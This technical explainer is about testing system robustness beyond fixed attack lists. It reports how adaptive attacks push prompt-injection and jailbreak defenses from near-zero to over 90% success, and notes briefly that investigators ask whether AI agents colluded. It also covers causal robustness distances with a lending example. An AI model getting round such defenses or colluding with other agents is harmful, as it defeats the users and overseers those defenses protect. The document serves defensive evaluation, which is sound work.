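Many developers test defenses for language models against a fixed list of known attacks, which is a very narrow search set. These defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defenses with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense they face. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For MetaSecAlign, for example, it rose from 2% to 96%.

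Some defenses depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. Against one of these, MELON, the automated attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the defense, and still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had none.

Automated attacks can also miss failures that people find. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The researchers conclude that a failed attack cannot prove that a defense is robust. They used different benchmarks for different defenses, so their figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

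Newer defenses often control what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that researchers still judge these defenses mostly by attacks chosen before the defenses existed. These defenses may be harder to get around than older ones, but a good score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of that.

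### A penalty instead of a ban

A wrong equation is most harmful when the test requires every scenario to satisfy it exactly, as the structural causal distance does. The real distribution can then lie outside the ball however large the radius, as can also happen with a hidden common cause.

One remedy is to search over a wider range of noise. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) learned to translate detailed causal models into simpler ones. They protected the translation against all noise distributions in a Wasserstein ball, and found that their method also did better than others when the structural equations were wrong. This makes sense because an error in an equation ends up in the inferred noise, as the −0.6A did in the education example.

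Ehyaei and colleagues also define a relaxed version of their distance, which permits every coupling but charges for breaking the causal structure:

relaxed distance^p = min over all couplings π of [ average of cost^p + κ · KL(π ‖ π⊗) ]

Here π⊗ is a version of π that respects the structure. The method constructs it by taking how π moves each noise term on its own and combining these movements as if they were independent. The KL divergence between π and π⊗ is 0 if π respects the structure, and κ sets how heavily departures from it are penalized.

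Take the earlier example in which unrecorded family wealth makes the noise terms for education and savings both 1 or both −1, although the tester assumes that they are independent. The cheapest coupling leaves the education noise unchanged and sets the savings noise to match it. This changes the savings noise by 2 for half of the people, at an average cost of 1. The divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, so for p = 1 the relaxed distance is 1 + 0.69κ:

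| κ | Distance to the real distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary distance) | 1 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 7.93 |
| Infinite (the structural distance) | infinite |

A ball of radius 2 includes the real distribution as long as κ is below about 1.44. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the relaxed distance approaches the ordinary distance as κ goes to 0 and the structural distance as κ grows. They also prove that the relaxed ball always contains the structural ball and lies inside the ordinary ball. The second proof assumes that both distributions have independent noise, so using the relaxed distance to cover hidden causes goes beyond what they proved.

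Their algorithm for the relaxed distance works as follows:

1. Estimate the equations and convert both sets of records into noise terms.
2. Calculate the distribution of each noise term, and the cost of moving every combination of noise terms to every other.
3. Start with some coupling. The penalty is the difference between two convex functions, which is hard to minimize directly, so replace the function being subtracted with a straight-line approximation near the current coupling.
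4. Solve the resulting convex problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the coupling until its totals match the required distributions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the coupling stops changing, then convert the noise terms back into records.

With 100 values for each noise term, the table of costs in step 2 has 100 million entries for two variables and 10⁴⁰ for ten, so the method as written suits only small models. It can also miss differences between populations, because step 4 matches the distribution of each noise term separately. In the wealth example, each term is 1 or −1 equally often in both populations, so the algorithm would report no difference. To detect hidden causes, a tester would have to change step 4 to match the joint distribution of the noise terms.

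The researchers don't give an efficient way to find the worst distribution in a ball, leaving that to future work. For now, the distance is more useful for checking whether a known scenario falls inside the search set. This check doesn't work for a scenario that depends on a variable missing from the model. There is also no formula for the right κ.

### Several candidate models

When the data do not settle which causal model is right, a tester can search under each model that fits. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, define the worst case in this situation as:

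max over models consistent with the data of [ max over shifts allowed under that model of the average loss ]

In the education example, a tester who considers both coefficients, 0.2 and 0.8, takes the larger figure for each kind of failure. That gives 1.41 for the gap between age and education, which is correct, and 2.27 for their sum, which is too high. Adding a candidate model can help the tester find failures they would otherwise miss, but it may also lead them to report failures that aren't real.

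Kostin and colleagues studied linear models in which hidden causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose incomes have differed between a lender's past datasets but debts have not. The lender then may not be able to tell from the data how much of the relationship between debt and default is causal, because several models fit equally well. The researchers prove that existing robust methods are not the best possible in such cases. On real gene expression data, a method that allowed for this uncertainty generalized better than the existing methods, and its advantage grew as more of the test data came from conditions absent from training.

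This safeguard fails if every candidate has the same error. Learning many models from one dataset does not prevent this, as LCSA's ten SCMs showed. The candidates should therefore differ on the points experts dispute, such as whether one variable affects another. The linear framework also assumes the equation for the outcome never changes, so it would miss a recession that makes borrowers with the same debts default more often.

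### Narrow and wide searches

A tester can also run the same test with and without the restriction. Suppose the restricted search finds failures for 40 of 1,000 loan applications, and the unrestricted search finds failures for those 40 and 150 more. If the tester reports both results, readers can see that the conclusion depends on how many of the 150 additional failures could really happen.

This gap can be large for prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that changed after each attempt, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defense. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Real attackers can also revise their attempts, so these additional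 failures are not false alarms.

A wider search can find fewer failures than a restricted one. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new injections for each defense, and these sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed attacks. It required every new injection to differ from the existing ones, so it could not reuse those that already worked. To avoid this problem, a tester should start the wider search from the failures that the restricted search found, and count those failures in the results of both searches.

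A small gap between the restricted and wider searches means either that the restriction made little difference or that the wider search was too weak to find more failures. Testers can tell which by planting a few known failures outside the restricted set and checking whether the wider search finds them. Even a strong wider search cannot test changes that both searches rule out. For instance, if both assume that agents don't communicate, comparing them cannot reveal that the agents do.

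### Replaying past incidents

Real incidents are a direct test of a restriction, because anything that has happened is possible. If the restriction excludes an incident, it is wrong, unless something has since made a repeat impossible.

Suppose a lender has 12 cases in which its model misjudged an applicant after a change in circumstances. The tester calculates the size of each change under the assumed equation. If several exceed the limit of 1.1, and in all of those education rose less than the equation predicts, the coefficient is probably too high. The tester should keep these 12 cases out of the data used to set the limit. Otherwise the limit will automatically fit them, and the test will provide little evidence that it allows other real failures.

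Replaying an incident requires a good record of it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of AI agents to establish which models were involved, what conditions and safeguards were in place, and whether the agents colluded. It also wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances. A tester can investigate this by changing one condition at a time in the replay. For example, if the agent still fails without a particular message in its inbox, a restriction that excludes that message would not hide the failure.

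Replays cover only incidents that someone noticed and recorded. They may miss a failure that looks like ordinary bad luck, such as when a model wrongly rejects a loan applicant who never complains. They also cannot include attacks that nobody has tried.

### Sampling the excluded failures

Someone still has to judge the 150 failures that only the wider search found. If there is no time to review them all, the tester can review a random sample. Suppose loan officers review 50 and judge every one to be impossible. The largest share r of real failures that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies:

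(1 − r)^50 = 0.05

This gives r ≈ 6%. If 6% of the excluded failures were real, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, up to about 9 of the 150 could still be real. Because the sample covers a third of the list, an exact calculation lowers this limit to 7.

The sample must be random, because reviewers who start with the strangest records will find impossible ones but learn little about the rest. It also helps to sample from each rule's exclusions separately. If one rule excluded only 5 of the 150 failures, a random sample of 50 from the full set has a 13% chance of including none of them, so the tester could miss an error in that rule.

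The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every real scenario. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to about 12%, or 18 cases. Testers can measure the share that reviewers recognize by mixing real but unusual applications into the sample without telling them. If the reviewers reject 10 of 20 such applications as impossible, the limit for the other records needs the same correction.

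When a sampled failure turns out to be possible, the tester should correct the rule that excluded it and review everything else the rule excluded, rather than just adding that record to the search set.

Reviewing all 150 would still miss any failures that the wider search didn't find. The 6% is also not an estimate of how often the system will fail in deployment, because a single real failure among the 150 could affect many applicants, or none for years.

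### What to disclose

Readers can judge a restriction only if they know what it excludes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states its exclusions clearly. Its attacker may change a pop-up and the appearance of pages that the attacker controls, but not the user's task, the agent's instructions and weights, or the defense. The paper also excludes changes to individual pixels and attacks through a compromised user or browser.

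A report on the lending test might include the following:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| What the adversary can change, know and observe | May change the applicant's data; knows the model; cannot see other applications |
| Causal assumptions and where they came from | E = 0.8A + U, fitted to last year's records; a coefficient of 0.2 also tested |
| Results of each search, and its computing budget | 40 failures in 1,000 with the restriction, 190 without it; one hour each |
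| Excluded failures and who reviewed them | 50 of 150 reviewed by two loan officers; none judged possible; up to 6% may be real |
| Replayed incidents | 12 replayed; 1 fell outside the search set |
| Changes that neither search allowed | Coordinated applications by several people |

If the test evaluates a defense, the report should also give the result without the defense. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, so even a useless defense would have scored almost perfectly.

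The tester should also report which changes would make the results out of date. For the lending test, this could be a new group of customers or a change in how the lender collects its data. For agents, it could be a new tool or a new service that several of them share. After such a change, the tester needs to check again whether the restriction excludes anything that can now happen.
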